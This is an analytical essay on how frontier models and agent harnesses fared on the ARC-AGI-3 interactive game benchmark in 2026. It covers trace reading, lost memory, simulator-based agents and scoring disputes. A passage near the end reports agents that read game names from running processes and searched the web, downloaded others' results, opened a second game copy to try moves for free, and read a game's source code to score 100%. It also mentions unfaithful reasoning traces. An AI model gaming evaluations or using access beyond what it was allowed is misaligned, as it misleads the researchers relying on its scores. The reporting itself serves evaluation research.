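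Stepping on the plus a second time would have settled the matter, because the key would have turned again. People turned the key again before entering the goal in 9 of 18 recordings, and the model did so in one of four games. Aioanei and colleagues suggest that a drive to understand may keep people investigating after they could have moved on, but note that the recordings can't establish a motive. The second test also uses extra actions, and the model in this example did realize its mistake later.

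### Settling too early and never settling

ARC Prize also found that Opus compressed what it had seen into a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had difficulty compressing it at all. In ka59, GPT-5.5 correctly identified two target outlines and a second character that the player can switch to, but it never committed to a plan based on them. In ar25, it named the mirror effect and then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

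Other systems may also settle on a model too early. Rodionov offers this as a possible explanation for why agents that write a simulator of each game did very well in some games and failed almost completely in others. An agent that commits to a wrong model will keep refining it instead of considering alternatives. Rodionov suggests having the agent maintain several models in parallel, which would also test the explanation.

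The contrast between GPT-5.5 and Opus is the least secure part of ARC Prize's analysis, because the two models' traces are different kinds of record. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the official tests, so ARC Prize used a separate "analysis mode" meant to get the model to describe more explicitly how it interpreted the game and what it might try next. A model may well list more possibilities when prompted to describe its interpretations. The analysis-mode traces also can't directly explain GPT-5.5's official score, which came from other games in another mode.

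Opus's traces may have the opposite problem. Anthropic says the reasoning text its API returns is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". A summary probably leaves out ideas the model considered only briefly, which would make Opus look more decided than it was. Length limits could remove more. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* says the test software trims long reasoning to keep each upload within 16 KB, although the tester's computer keeps the full version.

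These effects would all exaggerate the contrast that ARC Prize reported, but the contrast may still be real. Opus's clicks in ka59 fit the theory in its trace, and a summary can't have produced the clicks.

### From "did not" to "cannot"

Some people drew a much broader conclusion from results like these. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, said in a talk about cybersecurity that models score low on ARC-AGI-3 because they "can't really build a dynamic model of what's happening in the world" (Rolls and Wolf, 2026, *Training Frontier Models to Out-Think Hackers*). The Decoder wrote that Opus's false confirmation in ka59 fits the criticism that AI systems pick up statistical correlations instead of building causal world models.

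The recordings show that these two models usually failed to build a working model of the game in the setups ARC Prize used. Concluding that they cannot build one would require ruling out other reasons for the failures, which the analysis wasn't designed to do.

ARC Prize's post doesn't compare the failed games with successful ones. Liu and colleagues examined 119 games that AI agents won with the help of more elaborate harnesses. They found 593 wrong conclusions about the rules, roughly five per game, of which the agents later corrected 451. A model can evidently believe several false things about a game and still win, so finding a false belief in a lost game doesn't prove that it caused the loss. The important difference between wins and losses may be how often models correct their mistakes, which the post doesn't measure.

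A trace also contains what the model wrote, which may differ from what it computed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in their written steps but still reach the right answer through computation they don't write down. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that nine open-weight models often settled on an answer at a different point from where their traces stated it, most often because they kept writing after they had settled. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged a hint in 93.0% of its private reasoning traces but in none of its visible answers, so it also matters which of the two a researcher reads.

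Ignoring traces because of this would be a mistake. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that the objection does not justify rejecting written reasoning altogether. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. A model probably does need written reasoning to work out an unfamiliar game over dozens of moves.

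The records support some claims better than others. In cd82, Opus never stated the right plan in its trace or carried it out, so we can be fairly sure it wasn't using that plan, whatever its activations contained. It is much harder to know whether GPT-5.5 lost ls20 because it thought of Breakout, since its remark about Breakout may not have affected its choices.

The readers of the traces can also be unreliable. Aioanei and colleagues had AI agents read 50 recordings in which Qwen3.8-Flash-Next got stuck on a level and judge, among other things, whether the model had tested its theory before relying on it. The agents then reread 32 of the recordings without seeing the earlier answers.

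| Did the model test its theory? | Original reading | Rereading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8 | 21 |
| Partly | 15 | 10 |
| No | 9 | 1 |

The two readings agreed on 17 of the 32 recordings, or 53%. Readers who gave these answers in the same proportions but at random would agree on 32%. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.53 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.31

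A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Both readings used the same written instructions, but weaker evidence of a test was enough in the rereading. ARC Prize's human check should have caught some errors of this kind. Still, two careful readers can disagree about whether a model "never tested its theory", because deciding that from a trace takes judgment.

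Above all, ARC Prize didn't test whether changing the suspected cause changed the result. Aioanei and colleagues did this for one plausible cause, that models don't check their rules enough. They trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on examples of checking. Among replies that defined a rule in code, the share that also checked it against the game's record rose from 18% to 82%. But on 30 held-out games, the model completed 55 levels, down from 141 before the training.

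The experiment shows that fixing a fault that is obvious in the traces doesn't necessarily improve play. It doesn't prove that checking was harmful, because the model's median reply also grew from 378 to 1,370 tokens while the time limit stayed the same.

### Four explanations of one failed game

Opus's failure in cd82 has at least four possible explanations, which imply different things about its ability to build a world model. It may have been unable to make out the container or the picture in the grid of numbers (perception). It may have lost track of what it had learned (memory). It may have seen and remembered everything but not worked out the rules or the goal (modeling). Or it may have understood the game but failed to find the right sequence of actions (planning).

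An experiment could separate these by changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Show the grid as an image or a list of objects, without explaining what they do | Opus starts to win |
| Memory | Keep all its earlier reasoning and observations available | Opus starts to win, with no new information |
| Modeling | Tell it the rules and the goal | Opus starts to win, although a clearer view and a better memory didn't help |
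| Planning | Tell it the rules and the goal | Opus still loses, even though it correctly predicts what single actions do |

The tests also have to be combined. If Opus had trouble with both perception and memory, fixing only one might not help, and modeling would wrongly appear to be the problem.

Nobody ran this set of tests on cd82 in spring 2026, but other games provide partial evidence. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that perception is the main problem. In October 2026, Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several formats. Given the grid as raw numbers, the model failed after 200 to 300 actions. Given an image, it needed 12 to 24 actions. When it also had a description of the layout and could run Python code, it needed 6.

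An effect this large is hard to dismiss, but the experiment was very small, with one attempt per format. Banwait's action counts are also puzzling, because Aioanei and colleagues list a baseline of 22 actions for this level, and the fastest of the six people in their table took 13. Banwait may have counted several moves as one action or used a different version of the level.

ARC Prize takes the opposite view of perception in *ARC-AGI-3*, based on how well Opus 4.6 played TR87 with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model run Python, so a program could have found the objects for it. We therefore can't tell from this result how well Opus could read the grid unaided.

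Limited memory may well explain the failure in ar25, where Opus made the right discovery and then lost it. Each frame has 4,096 cells and takes up at least one character per cell. If the harness already dropped the oldest messages at 175,000 characters, as it did when OpenAI examined it in July, the history could hold at most 42 frames. By step 227, Opus would no longer have been able to see what happened at step 4, unless it had kept repeating it in its notes. After reading ARC Prize's analysis, OpenAI tested the memory explanation directly, and a later model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

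Lost memory also caused some failures in the games that Aioanei and colleagues studied, even though their harness kept much more history. In RE86, the model worked out that passing over a colored square changes a shape's color. After the harness cut the history, the model described the goal of a later level as unrelated to color.

Banwait tested planning on a harder level of ls20 by giving the model a briefing on the objects, the rules and how they fit together. The model ran out of actions when it had only screenshots, but won in 6 actions with the briefing. This is good evidence that planning wasn't the obstacle on that level. ARC Prize later observed that frontier models in general mostly play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

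Banwait goes further and blames the failure entirely on perception. That doesn't follow, because the briefing gave the model the rules as well as a clearer view, so it would have helped just as much if the problem had been modeling. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Banwait counts any wrong belief about "what an object is or does" as a perceptual error. But a wrong belief about what an object does is a mistake about the rules, and so a failure of modeling.

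The totals depend heavily on the choice of words. According to Banwait, perceptual errors account for 72% of the score that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next lost in the games where it stalled. Aioanei and colleagues studied the same model in a different harness and had AI readers pick a main cause for each of 109 failed attempts at a level. The readers chose a misread board or printout in 13 cases and a wrong theory of the level in 38. These counts are only weak support for the view that modeling was a bigger problem than perception, because the failures were hand-picked and the readers chose the same main cause only half the time when they went over 32 of them again.

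A model can also have a wrong theory because it never collected the evidence for a better one. In cn04, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next pressed one key, saw one piece move, and concluded that only that piece could move. It never clicked on another piece, whereas all six successful attempts at the level did so within nine actions. Telling the model the rules would also fix this failure, so the tests in the table would classify it as a modeling failure. To separate failures to explore from failures to model, one could show the model a recording of a good player's exploration and see whether it then works out the rules.

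Any of these tests needs many attempts, both with and without the change. Aioanei and colleagues returned to four points in games that the model had lost, restored the board and the conversation, and let it continue ten times from each. It completed the level in 19 of 40 attempts without help, so a useless fix tried once at each point would have seemed to work about half the time. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 hardly ever got past the early levels, so luck can't explain their overall result, but it could affect the diagnosis of a single game.

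With enough attempts, this method can identify a cause. In VC33, a bar had turned orange for one click and then gray again. The model missed the change because the harness showed it only the boards before and after a series of clicks. When Aioanei and colleagues added a note about the change, the model completed the level in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 9 of 20 without the note. They tried similar notes at points in three other games, where the model completed the level in 14 of 30 attempts with the notes and 14 of 30 without them.

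## May to December 2026: agents that write the game as a program

In the recordings that ARC Prize analyzed in May 2026, GPT-5.5 noticed the mirror effect in ar25 and the two target outlines in ka59, but never turned either into a plan. That same month, Rodionov reported that GPT-5.5 had completed every level of both games, and had also completed cd82 and cn04, on which Opus 4.7 had scored 0%. The difference was that GPT-5.5 could now write and run code and was told to keep an *executable world model*, a program that simulates the game and that the agent can check against what it has already seen.

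### Writing the rules of ls20

The agent receives a grid of 4,096 numbers, too many to write a rule for each, so it starts with functions that find objects in the grid, such as the player, the walls and the key in ls20. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this *state grounding* in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness, Schema, then has the model do *mechanism discovery*, which means finding out how each action changes the objects and writing the answer as code.

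In the first level of ls20, stepping on a white plus turns the key, and after one turn the key fits the goal. An agent that has stepped on the plus once might write this mechanism:

```
def simulate(state, action):
    new = move_player(state, action)
    if new.player == new.plus:
        new.key = new.goal_shape        # the plus makes the key fit
    return new
```

The rule is wrong, but it reproduces everything the agent has seen. Suppose the player later crosses the plus again. A comparison of the program's predictions with the real game would look like this (the step numbers are made up):

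```
step  9   on plus   predicted: key fits   observed: key fits             ok
step 12   on plus   predicted: key fits   observed: quarter turn too far MISMATCH
```

The agent now has to repair the program so that it accounts for both steps. A quick patch would be to add a rule that the first visit makes the key fit and every later visit rotates it a quarter turn. The mismatch would then disappear when the agent replayed all its past actions through the patched program. But on a level where the key starts two quarter turns away from fitting, the program would wrongly predict that the key fits after one visit, and the agent would send the player to the goal too early.

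To avoid patches like this, Rodionov's software repeatedly asks the agent to simplify its program by replacing special cases with shared rules. Here one rule covers both visits:

```
    if new.player == new.plus:
        new.key = quarter_turn(state.key)
```

This fits the record no better than the patch did, but it also makes the right prediction for the harder level.

Once the program passes the replay, the agent can use it to search for a way to win. A breadth-first search, for example, tries every sequence of one action, then every sequence of two, and so on until one reaches the goal. The search takes computing time, but only moves in the real game count toward the score. The agent then plays the sequence it found in the real game, and goes back to repairing the program if one of the program's predictions fails.

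Systems differ in how strictly they check predictions. Rodionov's replay check requires all 4,096 cells to match once any animation has finished. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) lets the program leave out cells it can't predict yet, such as the bar that counts steps. This saves the agent from modeling decoration, but if the program predicts nothing, the action goes ahead unchecked. *OPINE-World* uses each mismatch as a counterexample that the next version of the program has to explain. It has one agent play while another rewrites the program and tries to make it fail.

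A program can reproduce almost every recorded transition and still lack a rule needed to win. In the game sp80, Wu's agent had a program that reproduced 4,655 of 4,670 transitions. The agent searched about 410 million configurations for a way to win the last level and found none, because the program lacked a rule for how a moving trail is deflected. The animation between turns showed the deflection, but the agent had received only the final grid. After Wu gave it the animation frames, it found the rule and won the level in 57 actions.

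The earlier records already showed how many frames each animation had, and those counts contained clues, so Wu doesn't conclude that the images were necessary. Either way, the agent spent days searching inside a wrong model when it should have questioned the model.

### From 58% to 100% on the public games

Rodionov's May agent played each of the 25 public games once, starting from an empty workspace, and couldn't restart a game or return to an earlier level. With GPT-5.5 it scored 58.12% and fully solved 15 games, and with GPT-5.4 it scored 41.29% and fully solved 8. Both models ran at high reasoning effort. Results varied widely. In dc22, GPT-5.5 completed no levels in 1,586 actions, while GPT-5.4 completed four of the six.

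Outages and usage limits cut short seven of GPT-5.5's games, and Rodionov counted the score each had reached. Games that are going badly take longer and are therefore more likely to be interrupted, so rerunning the interrupted games would have replaced mostly bad results.

In July, Schema's developers used a more generous scoring rule. Claude Opus 4.8 played all the public games, Claude Fable 5 replayed those where Opus scored below 80, and the better score for each game counted. The result was 98.98%. They did the same with GPT-5.6 Sol, using higher reasoning effort for the second attempt, and got 95.35%.

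Keeping the better score can only raise the average. Wu saw GPT-5.6 Sol score 47.6 on a game and then 100 on a rerun with the same settings. Keeping the 100 would add 2.1 points to an average over 25 games. When Wu applied a best-of-two rule to an early version of Kepler, the score rose from 97.78% to 98.30% with Claude Opus 5 and from 93.95% to 95.51% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The effect on Schema could be larger, because the second attempt with Claude also used a different model. But reruns can't explain most of the gap between 95.35% and the 13.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the same public games in the official setup.

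Other systems reached top scores without writing a simulator. VISTA, a harness from researchers at MIT, shows the model each frame as an image, lets it reason in ordinary language and keeps every frame to refer to later. Wu lists its public scores as 100% with Claude Opus 5 and 98.27% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The chipmaker NVIDIA followed VISTA's design when it adapted its general-purpose agent AVO to the games, because it didn't want to add a world-model layer made for ARC. Wu lists AVO at 100% too.

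Some systems that do write simulators scored much lower. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists OPINE-World at 78.4% and DreamTeam, in which six agents build and revise a shared program, at 38.1%. These systems came out at different times and differ in many ways besides whether they write a simulator, so their ranking is weak evidence of how useful simulators are.

### Taking the program away

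Between June 25 and July 15, 2026, Rodionov ran a more controlled comparison. It used four versions of a simplified agent, each with one more requirement than the last:

- The *textual* version keeps a written description of the game.
- The *executable* version also maintains a simulator and a planner, in any form it likes.
- The *simplification* version also gets regular prompts to make its program simpler and more general.
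- The *verification* version also has to reproduce every recorded frame exactly, and gets a fixed program structure and ready-made checking tools.

Each version played the 25 public games once with each of two models at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 400 games. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
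| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |
| Average | 51.5 | 49.8 | 53.8 | 58.3 |

Adding only the simulator requirement lowered the score in three of the four settings. Rodionov suggests that with GPT-5.5, maintaining the simulator took effort away from solving the game. Prompts to simplify helped in every setting except the weakest, where the agent may have damaged its model by rewriting it before it was stable.

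The verification version came first in all four settings. If the four versions were equally good, one of them would do this by luck about 1 time in 64, so its advantage is probably real. The size of the advantage is much less certain. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verification version scored 4.76 on r11l, where the simplification version scored 100. That one game lowered the verification version's average by 3.8 points, more than twice its final lead of 1.7 points.

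It is also unclear which part of the verification version helped, because Rodionov didn't test its fixed program structure, extra tools and replay check separately. The verification version used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the textual version (weighted by price), and more reasoning was a better use of the money. The textual version of GPT-5.5 at extra high effort scored 72.51%, against 65.64% for the verification version at high effort, and used a third of the tokens.

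The model and effort level mattered more than the version. The average score across the four versions rose from 34.4% with GPT-5.4 at high effort to 72.5% with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort.

Rodionov then tested the textual and verification versions with GPT-5.6 Sol, after making the same updates to both:

| Reasoning effort | Version | Public score | Levels completed | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
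| Extra high | Textual | 92.34% | 178 of 183 | not reported |
| Extra high | Verification | 98.97% | 183 of 183 | 8,347 |
| Maximum | Textual | 95.97% | 183 of 183 | 10,111 |
| Maximum | Verification | 98.77% | 183 of 183 | 7,758 |

The human baselines for these levels add up to 17,135 actions. At maximum effort, the textual version finished every public game with 41% fewer actions in total, without having to maintain a simulator. Rodionov, whose first agent was built around a simulator, concludes that none of the three requirements was necessary for this model on these games.

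The textual version could still run Python, write a short script for a difficult puzzle and reuse it later in the same conversation. The study therefore shows only that an agent can do well without maintaining a full simulator. It didn't test how agents would do with no code at all.

With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the textual version also scored almost the same (58.85%) as the May agent (58.12%), which had a simulator, simplification, replay checks and a plan executor. The two agents differ in other ways, but the similar scores suggest that most of the improvement over the official setup came from something they share. Both can run code, save files and keep one conversation going through a game unless a crash interrupts it. They also get up to 1,500 actions per level, while official tests stop a model at five times the human baseline. The ablation didn't vary any of these shared features.

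Access to old observations may explain much of the agents' performance. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* cites research on PRO-LONG, a harness that stores the game's history in a log and retrieves only the relevant parts. PRO-LONG scored about as well as Schema and another specialized harness while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens.

One smaller change in Rodionov's study addressed agents' tendency to settle on a wrong theory. In a run that Rodionov discarded after a computer restarted, an agent had taken 1,008 actions on a level with a human baseline of 61. Rodionov then restored an older feature that interrupts an agent after many failed actions and prompts it to consider what clue it might have missed. The verification version's score with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort rose from 74.78% to 82.01%. The new version also had a faster connection to the game,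 so the prompt may not account for the whole increase.

### Nine hours on one graphics card

All the scores so far in this section come from the public games. The ARC Prize competition tests systems on hidden games, under much tighter limits. As in the ARC-AGI-2 track, the systems run offline, and each has nine hours on a single graphics card to play the whole set.

Early entries did very badly. One of the winners of the first milestone prize was The Duck, a harness from Tufa Labs in which a small Qwen model (27 billion parameters) writes Python as it plays. ARC Prize reports that the team was surprised to find that its hand-designed tools made the results worse. Banwait later scored 16.53% in the official Kaggle evaluation and described this as 13.7 times the first milestone winner's score, which implies that the winner scored about 1.2%.

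In December, Frieder reported 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Frieder removed parts of the model and stored much of the rest in three bits per number so it would fit on one card alongside several agents. The agents test ideas about a game in short batches of actions and keep what they learn in files. After six hours, one of the final submissions switches to a version of the model that had extra reinforcement learning before the contest.

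Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, ahead of Fields Model, according to Faisal. Tufa's system wasn't necessarily worse than Frieder's, because their scores may come from different leaderboards. Kaggle shows a public leaderboard during the contest, so entrants can submit several times and report their best result, but it picks the winners using a separate private leaderboard. Faisal doesn't say which leaderboard the 72.56% comes from, though it is presumably the private one. The $700,000 Grand Prize for this track remains unclaimed.

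Despite its name, the public leaderboard doesn't use the 25 public games. Banwait describes the games in the Kaggle evaluation as undisclosed. Frieder's result is therefore good evidence that an agent can record a game's rules in files and scripts and use them well when neither the model nor the developer has seen the game before.

### What a perfect public score can hide

The near-perfect scores on the public games are weaker evidence. Models such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after these games, so the games may have been in their training data. Rodionov removed the games' names and every mention of ARC from the agent's workspace, which makes it harder for a model to recall a solution, but the model could still recognize a game by its appearance. Developers also improve their harnesses by watching them play these 25 games. ARC Prize says on its community leaderboard that it can't verify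 the scores developers report for the public set.

Agents that can run code have also found answers they weren't supposed to have. In early versions of Rodionov's setup, an agent could learn a game's real name from the list of running programs and then search the web for it. One GPT-5.5 agent appears to have downloaded a record of someone else's results for dc22. A GPT-5.4 agent seems to have opened a second copy of a game, where it could try moves without using up actions. Rodionov discarded these results and closed the loopholes.

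Wu found a worse case in Kepler. An agent searched its folders, found the source code of the game it was playing, and read all 2,172 lines. It scored 100% without making a wrong prediction, and Wu had been citing the game as evidence that the harness worked. A clean rerun scored 46.91%. The usual check on an executable world model is whether it predicts the game correctly, which can't detect this problem because the game's own code predicts the game perfectly.

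Kepler's final score of 100% with Claude Opus 5 counts only a replay. The agent first learns a game and writes down a solution for every level, and a simple program then plays those solutions. The scored levels took 7,292 actions, but the logs contain at least 13,688, not counting resets. Wu says the score doesn't measure how efficiently the agent learned the games. The score therefore can't be compared with the official results or with Rodionov's, which count actions from the first exploratory one onward.

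I think a more basic objection, that an agent with a simulator has handed the hard part of the game to software, is mostly wrong about where the understanding comes from.

 

The harnesses contain no rules for any game, so the model has to discover what the plus does before it can write the rule. The simulator in sp80 didn't help until the agent learned about the deflection. The harnesses do instruct the model to form hypotheses, test them against the record and plan with the ones that pass, which is advice ARC Prize's human testers didn't get.

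The method seems to matter more for some models than for others. Wu cites a test in which Anthropic's ordinary coding tool, Claude Code, scored 96.2% on the public games at the first attempt with an 11-line prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% with the same minimal setup, compared with 95.97% in Kepler. The open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also did far better in Frieder's system than in Banwait's, although Frieder gave it extra training and attributes the result to many small improvements.

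Wu tried to measure Kepler's contribution by giving six agents the same games without its tools or instructions, but all six found the tools elsewhere on the computer and used them, so the comparison was worthless. Kepler's search program also crashed every time an agent ran it. Nobody noticed through five rounds of testing because the agents wrote their own search programs and kept winning, so these models evidently didn't need anyone to build a planner for them. GPT-6 Astra later went further in the official tests, where ARC Prize saw it write down game mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand.

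## July 2026: how much of the failure was lost memory

Coding agents such as Rodionov's gave a model both better memory and coding tools. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the effect of better memory without the tools. It changed how its model GPT-5.6 Sol kept track of a game, and reports that this raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Earlier that month, Sol had scored a record 7.8% on the semi-private games in the official setup and become the first verified frontier model to solve a whole game. ARC Prize's analysis, quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, found that Sol almost always worked out the core mechanics but lost when a level required longer chains of inference, because it "can't compose what it's learned into a working plan".

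OpenAI found a simpler reason why Sol's plans might fail. The official harness deleted the reasoning behind each plan as soon as Sol made its first move.

### One turn in each setup

Suppose Sol is playing a game like ls20, in which stepping on a white plus turns a key. Sol first steps on the plus on turn 5. On turn 59, it reasons privately that the key needs two more quarter turns, so it should step on the plus twice more and then walk to the goal. Its visible reply is just "The plus turns the key. ACTION1". The harness finds the action name in the reply, makes the move, and returns the current level and the new frame as text.

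This is roughly what Sol can see on turn 60, if OpenAI's harness last summarized the history around turn 40:

| Information | Official setup | OpenAI's setup |
|---|---|---|
| Frames from turn 41 onward | Visible | Visible |
| Frames from turns 19 to 40 | Visible | Only in the summary |
| The first time the plus turned the key | Deleted | In the summary, if the summary mentions it |
| The note "The plus turns the key" | Visible | Visible |
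| The plan to step on the plus twice more | Deleted | Visible |

The official setup keeps 175,000 characters, enough for at most 42 frames. OpenAI's limit of 175,000 tokens holds about the same amount, because most of the text is grids and each cell takes one token. Sol may therefore have fewer old frames in full in OpenAI's setup, but it gains the summary and its own reasoning.

In the official setup, Sol therefore has to plan again on turn 60, and may come up with a different plan.

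### What the two settings changed

With its reasoning retained, Sol spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies. Adding compaction raised the score further. With both settings, Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens as in the official setup and won the six-level game that had stopped other frontier models after the first level.

A 25-point increase in the average score across 25 games is equivalent to a little over six games going from zero to a perfect score. That is too large to attribute to luck, although OpenAI doesn't report repeated runs.

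How much of the failure this explains depends on the score Sol is compared with. The two settings closed 72% of the gap between Sol's original score and 48%, OpenAI's estimate of the average human tester's score, but only 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

We can't tell how much each setting contributed to the improvement, because OpenAI published a score only for the two together. Some of the improvement may have little to do with memory. Truncation leaves the context window nearly full for much of a game, which OpenAI says can slightly impair performance. OpenAI also trains its models with their past reasoning available, so Sol may have played badly partly because the official setup was unlike its training. One test would be to keep the official harness but have Sol write its full plan in each visible reply. If Sol still did much worse than in OpenAI's setup, losing the plan couldn't fully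 explain its poor play.

### Why 38.3% doesn't beat 30.2%

Claude Opus 5 raised the official record to 30.2% on July 24, five days before OpenAI published its experiment. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts Sol ahead with 38.3%, but the two scores come from different games.

| Model and reasoning effort | Games | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | Semi-private | Official | 7.8% |
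| Claude Opus 5, high | Semi-private | Official | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | Public | Official | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | Public | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the 30.2% as a verified score. The foundation verifies frontier models on the semi-private games, and it tested Opus 5 only at high effort because it had little time.

Rough estimates of Sol's semi-private score with the new settings could put it behind or ahead of Opus 5. In the official setup, Sol's semi-private score was 59% of its public score, a difference of 5.5 points. If that ratio held with the new settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, behind Opus 5. If the difference in points held instead, Sol would have scored about 33%, slightly ahead.

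ARC Prize's testing policy now says that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, but its paper says the opposite. The scores from this period support the paper. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and about 1.5% on the semi-private ones, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Sol also scored higher on the public games.

The closest comparison in July is therefore 30.2% against 7.8%, in favor of Opus 5. ARC Prize attributes this lead to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections. It also solved five public games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. Compact notation such as equations is especially useful when the harness keeps only visible notes and discards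 reasoning, so Opus 5 may have lost less than Sol.

Opus 5 may also have had relevant practice, because Anthropic developed it after the format of the games became public. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

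Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, replied that the weak result on one unusual game could be an isolated regression, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later said Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, though by less than on ARC-AGI-3. Two games are too few to tell how much of the 30.2% came from practice with the genre.

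### Which setup is fair

OpenAI argues that a test should use a model the way its customers do, and ChatGPT and Codex both use the two settings. OpenAI says it previously traced surprisingly low scores on another public benchmark to a generic harness that dropped the model's reasoning.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later saw the same pattern with GPT-6 Astra, whose score rose from 62.7% with notes alone to 99.9%.

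ARC Prize defends the minimal setup by arguing that it gives the model all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. It also argues that using the same interface for every provider makes the scores comparable.

Astra's 62.7% gives the first argument some support, since a strong model did fairly well with notes alone. But ARC Prize says it tries to give people and AI the same testing procedure, and its human testers didn't forget their plans after every move. The models also have an advantage over those testers, an exact copy of the latest frames, so neither setup closely matches the human test.

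A practical problem with the second argument is that models respond differently to the same instructions. The March prompt included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." Claude models wrote out their thoughts, but GPT and Gemini models often replied with only the name of an action, which left them no notes. By June 1, ARC Prize had changed the prompt to explicitly invite models to record notes for later turns. It didn't retest the six models it had already tested, because that would have cost about $40,000.

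There was also a dispute about the API used to test the models. According to The Decoder, it was unclear whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style API without features that the Claude API already offered. If so, even the comparison between 30.2% and 7.8% may have favored Opus 5.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's approach. He considered general-purpose settings acceptable if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every API user can turn them on. He ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but thought it tolerable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and the cost.

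It is sensible to allow retained reasoning and compaction, which contain no hints about the games, but exclude harnesses that do, such as one with a strategy for finding keys and doors. Retained reasoning and compaction also make for a better test of whether a model can build a world model, because a low score without them may only mean that the model takes poor notes. The minimal setup is still useful for measuring how well a model copes when notes are all it can keep. ARC Prize now reports scores from both setups.

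### The spring failures reconsidered

OpenAI's experiment most directly undermines ARC Prize's July explanation of Sol's failures, because a model that loses its plan after every move will look bad at planning even if the plan was good. Alberto had already argued, before OpenAI published its results, that Sol seemed intelligent enough to solve many of the games if it could remember its plans.

OpenAI didn't rerun either of the two models that ARC Prize analyzed in the spring, so it's less clear how much lost memory affected them. It probably hurt GPT-5.5 the most. ARC Prize tested GPT-5.5 before the prompt change, so in its official games it may have had neither its past reasoning nor any notes. Its score of 0.43% is therefore very weak evidence about its ability to model a game. The prompt change also makes it hard to tell how much of the rise from 0.43% to Sol's 7.8% came from a better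 model.

Lost memory is a weaker explanation for Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote out its thoughts and still scored only 0.18%. A better memory would also have preserved its false theory about clicks in ka59, because retained reasoning can help a model keep wrong rules as well as correct ones.

Opus 4.8's attempt at dc22 in June is harder to classify. It completed three levels, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, trying five contradictory theories and repeating identical clicks. ARC Prize describes this as committing to a wrong sub-goal. But a harness that keeps at most 42 frames would have deleted much of the evidence against the early theories before Opus 4.8 reached the later ones. Forgetting could explain the repetition at least as well as a wrong sub-goal does, though it doesn't explain why none of the five theories was right.

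ARC Prize has also been inconsistent about what Opus 4.7 understood. In May, it reported that the model had inferred the mirror rule in ar25 by step 4. In June, it wrote that the model had taken 136 actions to get through the first level by brute force and "never verbalized the rule". The two reports may describe different recordings, but if they describe the same one, there is much less reason to think the model found the rule and then forgot it.

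Sol's score of 38.3% is still almost 10 points below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, who had no record of earlier frames to consult. The summaries may have left out important details, or Sol may have misread the grid, explored too little, inferred wrong rules or planned badly. OpenAI didn't publish a breakdown of the games Sol still lost.

However, Sol scored 92.34% on the same public games when run in Rodionov's textual agent, so the remaining failures don't show a fixed limit of the model. The agent's coding tools, instructions and higher limit on actions could each have made up for weaknesses that better memory alone did not fix.

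## September to December 2026: models pass the human baseline

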